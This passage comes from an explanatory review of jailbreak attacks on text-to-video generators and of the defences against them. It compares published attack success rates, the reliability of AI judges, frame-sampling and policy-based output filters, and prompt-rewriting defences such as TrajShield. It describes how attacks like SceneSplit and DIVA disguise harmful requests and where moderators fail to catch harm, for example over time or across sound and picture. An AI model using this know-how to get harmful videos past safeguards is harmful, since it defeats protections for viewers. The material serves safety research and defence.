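| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model | 91.1% | 83.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, a general model | 84.9% | 63.7% |

The system was 96.0% accurate on a new set of 2,085 pairs that were based on T2VSafetyBench and not used in its training. The best general model reached 88.2%, and the separate checks reached 83.7%. Joint checking helped, especially when the text alone showed no sign of harm.

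However, every unsafe pair in these tests had openly unsafe text, an openly unsafe picture, or both. The tests did not cover harmless text and a harmless picture that together lead to harm, which separate checks cannot catch even in principle. The nearest evidence on that case is DIVA's test of Llama Guard 4, in which the model let 73.0% of the disguised pairs through. ConceptGuard might do better, but nobody has shown that it does.

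If ConceptGuard made mistakes equally often on safe and unsafe pairs, and one request in 1,000 were unsafe, it would flag about 24 harmless requests for every unsafe one. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to a further check, but not if it leads to a refusal.

When ConceptGuard detects a risk, it weakens the forbidden concepts in the encoded prompt and has an image editor change the picture before CogVideoX makes the video. In a test with 100 unsafe inputs, this reduced the share of harmful videos from 90% to 10%. The share was 80% with SAFREE, an earlier defence that works only on the text, and 62% when only the picture was edited. Like the RunawayEvil results, these figures suggest that treating only one input leaves most of the problem in place. Ma, Cai and colleagues did not test these repairs against an attacker who knew about them.

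When the text and the image each look harmless, a filter would again have to predict the video, this time from both together. DIVA's search already does this with a model that handles text and images. For the pin photograph and the sentence about the moving hand, a good prediction would mention a burst balloon, so even a word list could block the request. But DIVA's check on meaning did not detect that the most heavily disguised pairs were less likely to cause harm, so a service would have to measure how well such predictions match the videos its generator makes.

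## What the published success rates measure

A success rate such as SceneSplit's 84.1% on Hailuo depends on the attack, but also on the requests, the service, the number of attempts and the judge. Research teams have chosen those other four factors differently.

### How often plain requests succeed

Plain requests from T2VSafetyBench already get unsafe videos out of commercial services fairly often. Lee and colleagues measured success rates of 30.5% to 40.9% on five services, Peng and colleagues 32.7% to 39.2% on four, and Li and colleagues 41.4% to 47.5% on three. The table averages these rates over each team's services and compares the average with the success rate of the team's own attack.

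| Attack | Plain requests | With the attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SceneSplit (five services) | 36% | 77% | 41 points |
| BSB (four services) | 36% | 64% | 28 points |
| DIVA (three services) | 44% | 72% | 28 points |

The plain wording alone reaches between about half and three fifths of each headline figure.

The benchmark's broad definition of harm accounts for part of the base rate. Its illegal-activities category covers any video that depicts theft or drug use, which would include most crime films. One copyright prompt, an example given by Miao and colleagues, is for a video of friends sharing a bucket of KFC chicken in a park. A public-figure prompt is for a video of the actor Tom Holland exploring a futuristic city. A service might well allow some of these videos. In Peng and colleagues' tests on Sora 2, plain requests succeeded 64% of the time for illegal activities and 56%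 for misinformation, but only 4% for pornography.

The benchmark's prompts also complicate the baseline, since older jailbreak methods produced 845 of the 4,400 in its first version, or about 19%. Miao and colleagues compared prompt sources in a small test on pornographic content. On Pika, which had only a text filter, prompts written by GPT-4 produced unsafe video 6.3% of the time, while prompts from three older attacks did so 28.6% to 50.0% of the time. On Open-Sora, which had no filter, the order reversed, with rates of 81.3% for GPT-4's prompts and 28.6% to 38.5% for the older attacks. The percentages are consistent with only 13 to 16 cases per source, but the gaps are large. A random sample that includes prompts from older attacks will tend to overstate the base rate on a filtered service and understate it on an unfiltered one.

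Chen and colleagues removed these prompts and measured base rates of 28% to 35%, near the bottom of the range that the other teams found. The old attacks therefore probably add no more than a few percentage points to the other teams' base rates, although the teams tested partly different services and versions.

### Three results for SceneSplit on Sora 2

Three teams measured SceneSplit's success rate on Sora 2 and got 68.6%, 52.3% and 58.2%. The lower half of the table shows each average recalculated over the 11 categories that all three teams tested.

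| | Lee and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 in each of 11 categories | 50 in each of 14 | 20 in each of 14 |
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-30B |
| SceneSplit, as published | 68.6% | 52.3% | 58.2% |
| Plain requests, as published | 30.5% | 32.7% | 41.4% |
| SceneSplit, shared categories | 68.6% | 61.1% | 59.1% |
| Plain requests, shared categories | 30.5% | 37.3% | 43.2% |
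| Gain, shared categories | 38 points | 24 points | 16 points |

Much of the disagreement over SceneSplit's success rate comes from the choice of categories. Lee and colleagues left out public figures, copyright and coherent contextual risk, and SceneSplit does poorly on at least the first two. On the shared categories, the gap between the highest and lowest results shrinks from 16 points to 9.5, and chance could account for a good part of the remaining gap. The gap also narrows on Kling 1, where Lee and colleagues reported 78.6% and Peng and colleagues reported 56.0%, or 65.6% on the shared categories.

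The team with the highest success rate for SceneSplit also had the lowest rate for plain requests, so its measured gain is more than twice the gain in Li and colleagues' tests. All three teams found that SceneSplit beats plain requests on Sora 2, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but estimates of its size range from 16 to 38 points.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Two rates may measure different things, or measure the same behaviour inaccurately. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies this distinction to chatbot attacks, separating choices about attempts and aggregation from the accuracy of the judge. Both problems affect the results for SceneSplit.

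Published success rates measure different things depending on how many attempts an attack gets per request. Lee and colleagues allowed SceneSplit up to 15. Peng and colleagues followed each rival attack's original procedure as closely as they could, which would preserve that allowance. Li and colleagues limited their own attack to one attempt and appear to have given SceneSplit the same limit. They measured a 61.1% success rate for SceneSplit on Hailuo, close to the 56.4% that Lee and colleagues measured with one attempt and far below the 84.1% that Lee and colleagues measured with up to 15. The two groups tested different versions of Hailuo, so this comparison is only suggestive.

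A single attempt in Li and colleagues' tests would also explain a much larger conflict between results on the open model LTX-Video, where SceneSplit reached 82.3% in Lee and colleagues' tests and 49.4% in Li and colleagues'. On two other open models, CogVideoX and VideoCrafter, Li and colleagues found that SceneSplit scored 5 and 7 points lower than plain requests. They attribute this to open models' difficulty in combining separate scenes. That difficulty may explain failures on a first attempt, but the 82.3% on LTX-Video suggests that retries can overcome it.

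### What 20 requests can show

The results differ most for copyright requests on Sora 2, where SceneSplit succeeded on 10% of Peng and colleagues' 50 requests and 75% of Li and colleagues' 20.

Small samples produce large accidental differences, and a confidence interval shows how large. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n randomly chosen requests, then the range

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

will contain the true rate about 95% of the time. With 20 requests and a result of 50%, the range runs from 28% to 72%. With 50 requests it is 36% to 64%. An average over 220 requests is uncertain by about 7 points either way, and an average over 700 by about 4.

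The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where it gives a range of almost no width. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better formula for these cases in 1927. By his formula, a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Lee and colleagues' finding that no plain pornographic request succeeded on Sora 2 is therefore consistent with the 4% and 5% that the other two teams measured.

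When Lee and colleagues reran SceneSplit on Veo 2 with newly written starting prompts, the average success rate barely changed, going from 78.2% to 77.3%. The rate for misinformation fell from 80% to 70%, a difference of two requests out of 20. Many of the differences between categories in the attack papers are of this size, so they are weak evidence of which categories a service guards best.

Chance does not explain the difference between the two copyright results. Wilson's formula gives ranges of 4% to 21% for Peng and colleagues' figure and 53% to 89% for Li and colleagues', which do not overlap. SceneSplit does not explain the difference either, because the success rates for plain copyright requests differed nearly as much, at 10% and 55%.

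The judge is the most likely cause of the difference. The benchmark's copyright category covers unauthorised use of copyrighted or trademarked material, such as a famous logo. One judge may score any visible logo on a chicken bucket as a full match. Another may find no infringement in a video of friends eating fried chicken, or may consider the lettering too garbled to count. Plain copyright requests succeeded 6% to 16% of the time on the four services Peng and colleagues tested and 25% to 55% of the time on the three Li and colleagues tested, so the difference seems to depend more on the team than on the service.

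OpenAI may also have changed Sora 2's filters between the two tests. Now that the company has withdrawn the product, outside teams cannot easily rerun either test to find out.

### Repeated attempts

Lee and colleagues report their results at several limits on the number of attempts, so readers can see how much of SceneSplit's headline rate depends on retries.

| Service | Plain request, 1 attempt | SceneSplit, 1 attempt | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 15 |
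|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | 33.1% | 42.7% | 60.9% | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| Hailuo | 40.9% | 56.4% | 72.3% | 83.2% | 84.1% |

SceneSplit's first attempt accounts for about a fifth of its final lead over plain requests on Veo 2 and a little over a third on Hailuo. The rest comes from retries.

With 5 attempts, SceneSplit succeeded on Veo 2 about as often as the competing attack RPG-RT did with up to 15. To save money, Lee and colleagues tuned RPG-RT only on Veo 2 and used that version on every model. RPG-RT's success rate was 16 points lower than SceneSplit's on Veo 2 and 34 points lower on Sora 2. The gap may be wider on Sora 2 partly because RPG-RT was not tuned on it.

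It is tempting to predict the effect of retries from the earlier formula for independent attempts. For SceneSplit's first stage on Veo 2, the chance of at least one success in five tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.427)⁵ ≈ 94%

When Lee and colleagues wrote new scenes for each of the five tries, the actual figure was only 46.4%.

The formula fails because it gives every request the same chance. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each try, then the expected share of N requests that succeed within k tries is

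1 − (1/N) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, summed over all N requests

The success rate over several tries is always lower than the simple formula gives unless every request has the same chance of success. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 46 requests in 100 succeed on 93% of tries and the other 54 never succeed. The success rate is then about 43% after one try and 46% after five, which is close to what Lee and colleagues observed.

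The true mixture is probably less extreme. The five-try experiment used an average of 3.57 attempts, which is too many if almost all the successes came on the first try. Even so, some requests must be much harder to jailbreak than others. If all requests were equally difficult, five independent tries would reach a 46.4% success rate only if each try succeeded about 12% of the time, far below any plausible reading of the first-stage result.

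A limit on attempts does little against easy requests, which succeed almost at once. For difficult requests, an attacker gains very little by submitting more prompts of the same kind. Learning from each result, as SceneSplit normally does, helps more.

These experiments don't show how often plain requests would succeed with 15 attempts. If they behaved like SceneSplit's fresh tries, their success rate would hardly rise. But in the test of sequential-action requests by Cao, Guo and colleagues, plain requests succeeded more than twice as often over four tries as over one. A fair comparison would give plain requests as many attempts as the attack.

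### How well AI judges agree with people

An AI judge decides almost every success in these papers, and researchers usually defend it by citing its correlation with human ratings. In the first version of T2VSafetyBench, Miao and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 in most categories, but 0.68 for illegal activities and 0.60 for disturbing content. They suspect that the judge misses scenes that frighten people without showing blood or anything else explicit.

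Correlation with human scores is only weak evidence that a judge's success rate is accurate, because it measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, regardless of how high they are. Suppose people score three videos 20, 40 and 60, and the judge scores them 40, 60 and 80. The correlation is perfect, but with a cut-off of 50, people find one unsafe video and the judge finds two.

Such differences occur. The table compares the share of videos the AI judge rated unsafe with the share people rated unsafe, in selected results from the first version of the benchmark.

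| Videos | AI judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pika, disturbing content | 73.4% | 97.8% |
| Stable Video Diffusion, political sensitivity | 70.2% | 49.6% |
| Open-Sora, public figures | 97.3% | 87.2% |
| Pika, average of all categories | 53.4% | 59.0% |
| Open-Sora, average of all categories | 53.9% | 52.1% |

The AI judge was too lenient in some categories and too strict in others, and these errors largely cancel in the averages. AI judges are therefore more reliable for a whole benchmark than for a single category. Even the averages can put two systems in the wrong order when their scores are close. The judge rated Open-Sora slightly less safe than Pika, but people rated Pika clearly less safe.

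Later studies find that AI judges and people agree closely on overall results. The AI judge's and human assessors' estimates of T2V-OptJail's gain were within 1.4 points of each other. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-30B, GPT-4o and human annotators on DIVA's videos and got similar averages from all three. Their comparison covers only DIVA's videos, so it would not show whether a judge scores videos from plain requests or from SceneSplit differently. Peng and colleagues kept the benchmark's procedure but used GPT-5 as the judge, which Miao and colleagues had not compared with people.

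Random errors by the judge tend to make an attack look less useful than it is. Suppose the service returns a video for every request, and the judge flags a share s of the unsafe videos and, by mistake, a share f of the safe ones. If the true rate of unsafe videos is u, the measured rate is

s × u + f × (1 − u)

If a judge flags 90% of harmful videos (s) and 10% of harmless ones (f), a true base rate of 20% becomes 26% and a true attack rate of 60% becomes 58%, so the gain shrinks from 40 points to 32. In general, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by s − f, provided that s and f are the same for both sets of videos.

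That condition may not hold for jailbreaks. Li and colleagues' judge receives the original forbidden request along with the frames, as the benchmark prescribes, although the generator received a milder one. If the original request was for a bursting balloon and the frames show a whole balloon and then scraps of rubber, the judge may score the video as a partial match. Without the request, it might have identified only a messy floor. The judge is instructed to assess only the frames, but the request may still affect its score in ambiguous cases, which indirect attacks probably produce more often than plain requests do.

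Success rates also depend on how frames are sampled. Sampling one frame per second can miss unsafe content that lasts a fifth of a second. Miao and colleagues considered that rate sufficient because video models in 2024 produced only gradual changes, which is less true of current models. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if a single frame is judged unsafe, which risks counting harmless videos as successes. If their judge mistook 2% of harmless frames for unsafe ones, and these errors were independent, about 18% of harmless five-second clips would count as successes, at ten sampled frames per clip. Errors on neighbouring frames are probably correlated, which would lower this figure.

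The score also doesn't measure whether the attacker got what they asked for, because the judge compares the video with the definition of a category, not with the attacker's request. When Lee and colleagues softened SceneSplit's wording more aggressively, the attack's success rate on Veo 2 rose from 78.2% to 80.9%, while the videos' captions moved further from the original requests. A service that cares only about the rule "no bursting balloons" has reason to count every burst, but measuring how useful the attack is to a particular attacker requires a stricter test.

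### Seven methods under one set of conditions

In September 2026, Fang and colleagues used a stricter measure to compare their own method, TempQ-Jail, with six earlier attacks. They tested all seven on the same open model, CogVideoX-5B, with the same text filter, requests and judge, and allowed up to ten attempts per request. The strict measure is their four-part definition of success, and the basic measure drops the requirement that the harm last long enough.

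| Method | Basic success, 10 attempts | Strict success, 10 attempts | Strict success, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempQ-Jail | 79.7% | 65.4% | 48.9% |
| DACA | 72.9% | 61.4% | 43.4% |
| T2V-OptJail | 77.1% | 57.1% | 44.3% |
| BSB | 47.1% | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| SceneSplit | 35.7% | 24.3% | 12.9% |
| SPARK | 25.7% | 21.4% | 17.7% |
| Two Frames Matter | 27.1% | 20.0% | 13.1% |

The ranking of attacks in Peng and colleagues' tests is almost the reverse of what the original papers would suggest. DACA did worse than plain requests on every service they tested, with success rates between 16.7% and 20.7%, while BSB reached 60.4% to 69.6%. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, DACA beats BSB by 23 points. The order also depends on the measure, since T2V-OptJail leads DACA on basic success but trails it on strict success after ten attempts.

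The low-scoring methods mostly got past the filter. When Fang and colleagues tested DACA, SceneSplit, SPARK and Two Frames Matter, between 73% and 89% of attempts passed the filter but produced a video without the intended harm. The filter blocked none of the prompts from Two Frames Matter, yet only 2.2% of those attempts met the strict definition of success. In the three-step formula, P(I) was close to one and P(H | I) was very small.

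The filter was a small language model, GPT-4o mini, instructed to block prompts that explicitly describe unsafe content. Extra subtlety doesn't help an attacker get past such a filter, and it makes the prompt vaguer. Commercial services may have stricter filters, against which subtler attacks would be more useful.

The generator's settings also put attacks that depend on time at a disadvantage. Each clip had 17 frames and lasted about two seconds. A prompt with four scenes gets roughly four frames per scene, and a video that must show a whole balloon, its burst and the scraps has little time for each. Li and colleagues used a newer version of CogVideoX, without a filter, to generate higher-resolution clips of about five seconds. SceneSplit succeeded 63.1% of the time in their test, compared with 35.7% within ten attempts in Fang and colleagues' test. The two teams used different judges and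 requests, but the short clips probably explain much of the gap.

Fang and colleagues also fixed each method's list of prompts in advance, which let them compare different limits on attempts fairly. But this removed the feedback that SceneSplit relies on, which had added 14 points to its success rate on Veo 2 within five tries. The choice of requests may also have affected the results. Of 90 candidates, the team kept the 70 for which every method could supply at least ten prompts, and these cover only six kinds of harm.

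TempQ-Jail's first place is open to doubt. It led DACA by 4 points after ten attempts, but with 70 requests each rate has a margin of error of about 11 points. Its ranking model was also trained on 450 earlier trial results, which do not count towards the ten attempts. Half of its prompts imitate DACA or T2V-OptJail, its two strongest rivals in this test, and these imitations made up two thirds of the prompts it ranked in the top five.

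Jiayang Liu co-authored TempQ-Jail and two of the competing methods, T2V-OptJail and BSB. The team therefore has an interest in how those two methods scored, but the overlap did not consistently help them. T2V-OptJail came near the top, while BSB fell far below its published rates.

The comparison has no row for plain requests, so it is unclear how much of DACA's 61.4% comes from its method of splitting a scene into parts. With up to ten attempts and a filter that looks only for explicit wording, plain requests might have failed nearly every time, or modestly rephrased ones might have matched DACA.

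## Checking the finished video

The filter in Fang and colleagues' comparison checked only prompts, and most prompts from several of the attacks got past it. An output filter checks the video instead. An attacker can word a request for a bursting balloon mildly, but the clip is of little use unless it shows the burst, which the filter can look for. To get past this filter, the attacker has to disguise the footage, which often spoils it. For example, hiding the burst behind a sofa removes most of what the attacker wanted to see.

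### How many frames to check

How much a frame-sampling filter catches depends on how many frames it takes. Suppose forbidden content stays on screen for d seconds and the filter takes r evenly spaced frames per second. If the content is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance that at least one sampled frame shows it is

d × r, up to a maximum of 1

The table applies this to a burst that is visible for 0.4 seconds in a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second.

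| Frames checked per second | Frames checked in the clip | Chance that one shows the burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40% |
| 2 | 20 | 80% |
| 2.5 | 25 | 100% |
| 24 (every frame) | 240 | 100% |

Checking all 240 frames takes 24 times as much compute as checking one per second, but 25 evenly spaced frames are enough to include one from this burst. Checking every frame gives the classifier about ten frames from the burst instead of one. That helps if it often misclassifies single frames, although neighbouring frames look so alike that it may misclassify them all. Every extra frame also adds a chance of a false alarm on a harmless clip.

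Some systems sample a fixed number of frames, regardless of the clip's length. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* that most video-language models, which take in frames and text and answer in text, sample 8, 16 or 32 frames. Sixteen frames give a 64% chance of catching the 0.4-second burst in a ten-second clip, but only 21% in a 30-second clip, a length that ByteDance's newest generator already reaches. Such a filter therefore becomes less likely to catch a short burst when a service lengthens its clips.

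Most attackers want the harmful content to last, and sampling one frame per second captures at least one frame of anything that stays on screen for a full second.

### Acts that no single frame shows

Denser sampling does not help when every frame looks harmless on its own. A clip of a pickpocket might show two people pressed together in a crowd, a hand near a coat, and one of them walking away, with no single frame showing a theft. Nearly half of the harmful clips that Cao, Guo and colleagues studied were of this kind.

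Zou and colleagues express the difference as two tests on a video with frames v₁ to v_T. The video fails the static test if any single frame is unsafe, and the dynamic test if any stretch of frames is:

static risk = the largest S(vₜ), over all frames t

dynamic risk = the largest D(vₜ₁, …, vₜ₂), over all t₁ ≤ t₂

S and D are each 1 for unsafe content and 0 otherwise. An image classifier can estimate S. The dynamic test, D, is much larger because a 240-frame clip contains 28,920 different stretches of consecutive frames. It also has to recognise events such as a theft. In practice, a service needs a model that processes the whole sequence.

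### Reading a clip against a written policy

Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) built SafeWatch, a video-language model that takes a video and a set of written policies and returns a description of the video, a yes-or-no flag for each policy and an explanation. A moderator can add a rule by writing it down, without collecting examples and training a new classifier.

SafeWatch first uses a small network to divide the video into events and takes one frame from each. A clip in which little happens needs few frames, and a sudden burst gets its own frame if the network recognises it as a separate event. SafeWatch then encodes the policies separately, in parallel, and treats them all as if they were in the same position, because a model that reads a long rulebook in order may give the later rules more weight. Finally, it scores the parts of each frame by their relevance to each policy and discards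 the least relevant. Discarding up to 90% of the visual data lowered performance by less than 1%.

The team trained and tested SafeWatch on a collection of two million real and AI-generated videos in six categories of harm. One AI model proposed a label for each event, others supported or opposed it, and a stronger model decided whether they agreed. People then checked a sample from each batch.

SafeWatch averaged 72.6% accuracy on real videos and 72.0% on generated ones, compared with 43.4% and 44.8% for GPT-4o. It took 3.9 seconds per video, and GPT-4o took 6.3. On three subjects absent from its training data (child safety, firearms and road accidents), it was between 78.5% and 87.8% accurate. GPT-4o was close behind on firearms and 11 points behind on road accidents.

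SafeWatch's accuracy figures overstate how much harm it catches, because the six harmful categories in its test also contain harmless videos, and the model gets credit for passing those. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLens*, moved the harmless videos into their own category and retested SafeWatch on the generated videos. Its accuracy on illegal activities was 23.1%, compared with 76.2% in the original paper. They also found several wrong labels in a random sample of the SafeWatch data.

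SafeLens, a rival system from Nahin and colleagues, spends little time on easy clips. It samples at most one frame per second, and a small classifier judges the clip from the internal state of a video-language model in about 0.04 seconds. If the classifier's confidence is below 90%, a slower stage captions every sampled frame and reasons through the policy in writing, which takes about five seconds. The average was 1.76 seconds per clip, which suggests that roughly a third of the clips needed the slow stage. The team trained SafeLens on 48,000 of the SafeWatch videos, after removing those that seemed to make the model worse.

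The table shows results on the generated videos, with the first column averaged over the six harmful categories. OmniGuard is another open moderation model.

| Model | Harmful clips put in the right category | Harmless clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.9% | 11.5% |
| SafeWatch | 54.3% | 9.2% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 41.2% | 14.7% |
| SafeLens, fast stage only | 70.7% | 12.4% |
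| SafeLens | 76.2% | 20.5% |

A harmful clip counts as an error here if the model put it in the wrong harmful category. A service would probably block such a clip anyway, so the first column understates how much a service would stop. SafeLens led, but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms as SafeWatch. Its slow stage increased detection by 5.5 points and false alarms by 8.1 points, a poor tradeoff for a service whose users mostly make harmless videos.

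Accuracy varied widely by type of harm. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 94.0% of sexual videos and 84.1% of violent ones, but only 28.3% of abusive videos and 16.4% of misinformation. Output filters therefore work best against harms that are visible in the frame, such as nudity and blood, and less well against harassment and deception, which depend on what the footage means to a viewer.

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents PerceptGuard, a moderation model for text, pictures, sound and video. Like SafeLens's fast stage, it classifies content in a single pass without writing out its reasoning. On a standard set of 800 violent and non-violent clips, it scored 96.3 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. SafeWatch scored 63.0, although Chen, Pinto and colleagues had reported 93.8% accuracy for it on a sample from the same collection.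 F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the size of the gap suggests that a moderation model's results, like an attack's, depend heavily on who runs the test.

### What video-language models miss

Video-language models can overlook plainly visible harmful content. Cao, Song and colleagues used three methods to insert violent, criminal or pornographic footage into 200 ordinary videos. They then asked five open models whether each video contained that kind of content. The table shows how often the models answered no.

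| How the harmful footage appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen for four seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Small picture in a corner throughout | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Semi-transparent layer over the whole video | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Sparse sampling explains much of the first row, since 16 frames from a two-minute video are about eight seconds apart. It cannot explain the other two rows, where every frame contained the harmful footage. Models compress each frame heavily to save computation, which blurs small details in a corner. The team also found that one model's image encoder recognised harmful videos much more often than the complete model did, so the model had detected harm that did not appear in its answer. That is a reason to keep an ordinary image classifier running alongside a video-language model.

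These models were fairly small, and an attacker who can only type prompts cannot paste footage into the result. The experiment still gives reason to be cautious about trusting a model's yes-or-no answer. When the models did report harm, they often described a harmless part of the video or gave timestamps past its end. Two benchmarks now test for this kind of error. *HarmVideoBench* (2026) examines whether models understand why a video is harmful, and *UNIVID* (2026) measures how many of the rule-breaking events a model's description mentions.

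The larger gap is in detecting meaning that is spread over a whole clip. In *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues, including a member of Kuaishou's Kling group, used AI agents to plan and generate videos in which every scene is harmless but the sequence is not. For example, a clip might insult an ethnic group by cutting from one innocent scene to another. People who watched the whole videos judged 96% of the harmful ones harmful, compared with 2.5% for people who saw only the separate scenes in shuffled order.

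The team gave the videos to more than 30 models, first with a general moderation instruction and then with a written policy that defined each category. The table shows the share of harmful videos that three leading models detected.

| Model | General instruction | With written policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% |

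The scoring was strict, since a model had to give both the right verdict and the right reason, and all three models now have successors. But the same weakness appeared on 128 real videos of this kind from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 35% of them with the policy, and GPT-5.4 detected 19%.

Increasing the number of frames from 8 to 64 changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points on the three models that the team tested for this, so the models were evidently seeing the relevant scenes but failing to connect them. Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5, on written explanations of how the scenes combine, and detection rose by more than 60 points in its strongest versions without more false alarms. Those test videos came from the same process as the training videos, which favours the trained model, but its detection of the real videos also rose sharply.

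### Sound

Many generators now produce speech, music and sound effects, which a frame classifier does not check. The usual remedy is to transcribe the speech and check the text. *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this for Sora 2 and also blocked attempts to make music that imitates living artists. A transcript is easy to check, but it contains only the words, so the bang of a balloon bursting off screen appears in neither the frames nor the transcript.

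Checking words and pictures separately also misses harm that comes from their combination, just as checking a prompt and a reference image separately does. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a study of short-video advertisements, gives general-purpose models the sampled frames and the transcript together so that one model can relate them. Models that process the sound itself still often miss such harm. Wang and colleagues made a second set of videos in which the pictures and the soundtrack are each harmless but together are not. People judged 98% of the harmful ones harmful, while Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 15.9% when given a general instruction and 36.4% when given the written policy.

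In a larger test, Jiang and colleagues ran 11,024 harmful requests through four generators that produce video with sound, although two could not handle every kind of request. Three experts and three AI models then judged all 32,592 resulting clips. The experts found 75.6% of the clips harmful and were unanimous on 96.3% of them. At least two of the three AI models agreed on harm in only 49.0% of the clips, so even if all those verdicts were right, the AI panel missed at least 35% of the harmful clips. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone missed at least 49%. People who inspected the errors found that the models had overlooked harm conveyed by sound and picture together, as well as harmful writing and symbols within the frames. Unlike the models, the experts had a description of the harm that each request was meant to produce.

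Seedance 2.0, one of the generators, is a commercial service with its own safeguards. It refused 3,804 of the requests and delivered 7,220 videos. The experts judged 3,750 of those videos (52%) harmful, and the AI panel flagged 40% of them. Even an imperfect panel like this one would probably have stopped many of the clips that Seedance's filters let through.

### Cost, delay and legitimate footage

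An output filter acts only after the service has used the computing power to generate a video, as Zou and colleagues point out, unless the service can stop generation midway. The filter can block an unsafe clip but cannot make it safe.

A large service could afford to check every video. SafeLens takes 1.76 seconds per clip on one data-centre chip, so a service that made a million clips a day would need about 20 such chips running constantly. SafeWatch takes 3.9 seconds, which would require about 45 chips if the hardware were comparable. The user waits a few seconds longer for a video that already takes time to make. A service can also leave slower checks until a user publishes a clip. Mitchell reports that OpenAI scanned videos again when users shared them to the Sora feed, and that human reviewers concentrated on the most serious harms.

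Errors on legitimate footage are harder to reduce. A shot of a wounded soldier may belong to a news report, a war film, a first-aid course or a clip that celebrates the injury, and the pixels may be the same in all four. Chen, Pinto and colleagues included in their training data borderline videos that people easily recognise as safe but that tend to mislead models. Jiang and colleagues tested six moderation models on 428 pairs of pictures and text that look unsafe separately but are harmless together, including fictional scenes and references to old works. The best model wrongly flagged 42.5% of them and the worst 78.3%. The benchmark used still images chosen to be difficult, so the rates on ordinary video should be much lower.

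In tests by Wang and colleagues, the three leading models passed at least 99% of harmless videos on sensitive themes when given the written policy. The same models missed more than half of the harmful videos, so they raised few false alarms partly because they rarely flagged any video.

A written policy can contain exceptions, such as allowing wounds in medical training. To test how well models follow such changes, Chen, Pinto and colleagues removed one subcategory at random from the forbidden list. SafeWatch's average accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-4o. That average also covers all the other rules, so it is weak evidence of whether the model applied the exception.

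A filter that makes an exception for medical training also needs information about the clip's purpose, which the footage often doesn't show. The service could pass the user's prompt to the output filter as context, but the filter's decision would then depend on the wording of the request again, and an attacker could describe a gory clip as a first-aid lesson.

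## Defences that act on the prompt or inside the generator

An output filter can block a parent's entire party video because it ends with a bursting balloon. Defences that act earlier can instead produce a harmless video from the same request. Some rewrite the prompt before it reaches the generator, and others change the generator's calculations as it removes noise from the clip.

### Rewriting the prompt

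*T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before it reaches the generator. The model explains the prompt's meaning and possible aim, lists the risky elements with a remedy for each, writes a safer version, and checks that version for remaining risk. The system also gives the model examples from a library of 143 harmless and 717 harmful videos with descriptions. For example, the model might change a request for a clown squeezing a balloon until the rubber flies to one for a clown holding a balloon with exaggerated care. After generation, T2VShield checks the video as a whole and in pieces of about 15 and 5 frames, and blocks it if any piece fails.

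The defence does not require access to the generator, so the team could test it on commercial services as well as open models. On 280 requests from T2VSafetyBench, it reduced the attack success rate from 52.9% to 17.2% on Open-Sora, from 31.3% to 14.7% on Pika, from 28.7% to 14.2% on Luma and from 75.5% to 9.1% on Kling.

Adding the examples reduced successful requests the most. With the same language model used only as a rewriter, 51.1% of requests on Open-Sora still succeeded. Adding the four stages lowered this to 44.7%, then the examples lowered it to 29.7% and the video check to 22.4%. In the main test, 17.2% of requests succeeded against the complete system on the same generator, so the exact size of each step is uncertain. The language model also mattered, with about a third of requests succeeding with the smallest of four rewriters and about 18% with the best.

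A list of risky elements is of little use when a prompt has none, as with a whole balloon and, later, scraps of rubber. TrajShield, the defence by Zou and colleagues, therefore predicts the sequence of events before it judges the prompt. A language model separates the scene and the user's apparent purpose from the action, then writes out the action as a beginning, a middle and an end, filling in what the prompt omits. It scores each moment k between 0 and 1 for harm in the moment itself, c(k), in the change from the previous moment, t(k), and in what would follow, p(k). The risk of the moment is

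r(k) = the largest of c(k), t(k) and p(k)

TrajShield finds the earliest moment whose risk exceeds a threshold and rewrites the action from there. If a child in a kitchen carries a balloon towards a cactus, the beginning might score 0.2 and the middle 0.8, because by then the balloon is about to touch the spines. The new prompt would keep the child, the kitchen and the balloon, but the child would steer the balloon past the plant. If no moment exceeds the threshold, TrajShield passes the prompt to the generator unchanged.

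Zou and colleagues tested TrajShield on 700 plain requests and six commercial services. With the defence in place, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 15.6% and 20.9%. They also compared TrajShield with simpler defences on three of the services.

| Defence | Pixverse 5.5 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 70.3% | 90.7% |
| Word list | 62.3% | 58.7% | 82.4% |
| Text classifier | 45.9% | 34.6% | 68.3% |
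| General rewriting by a language model | 31.3% | 42.2% | 51.6% |
| TrajShield | 15.6% | 16.0% | 20.9% |

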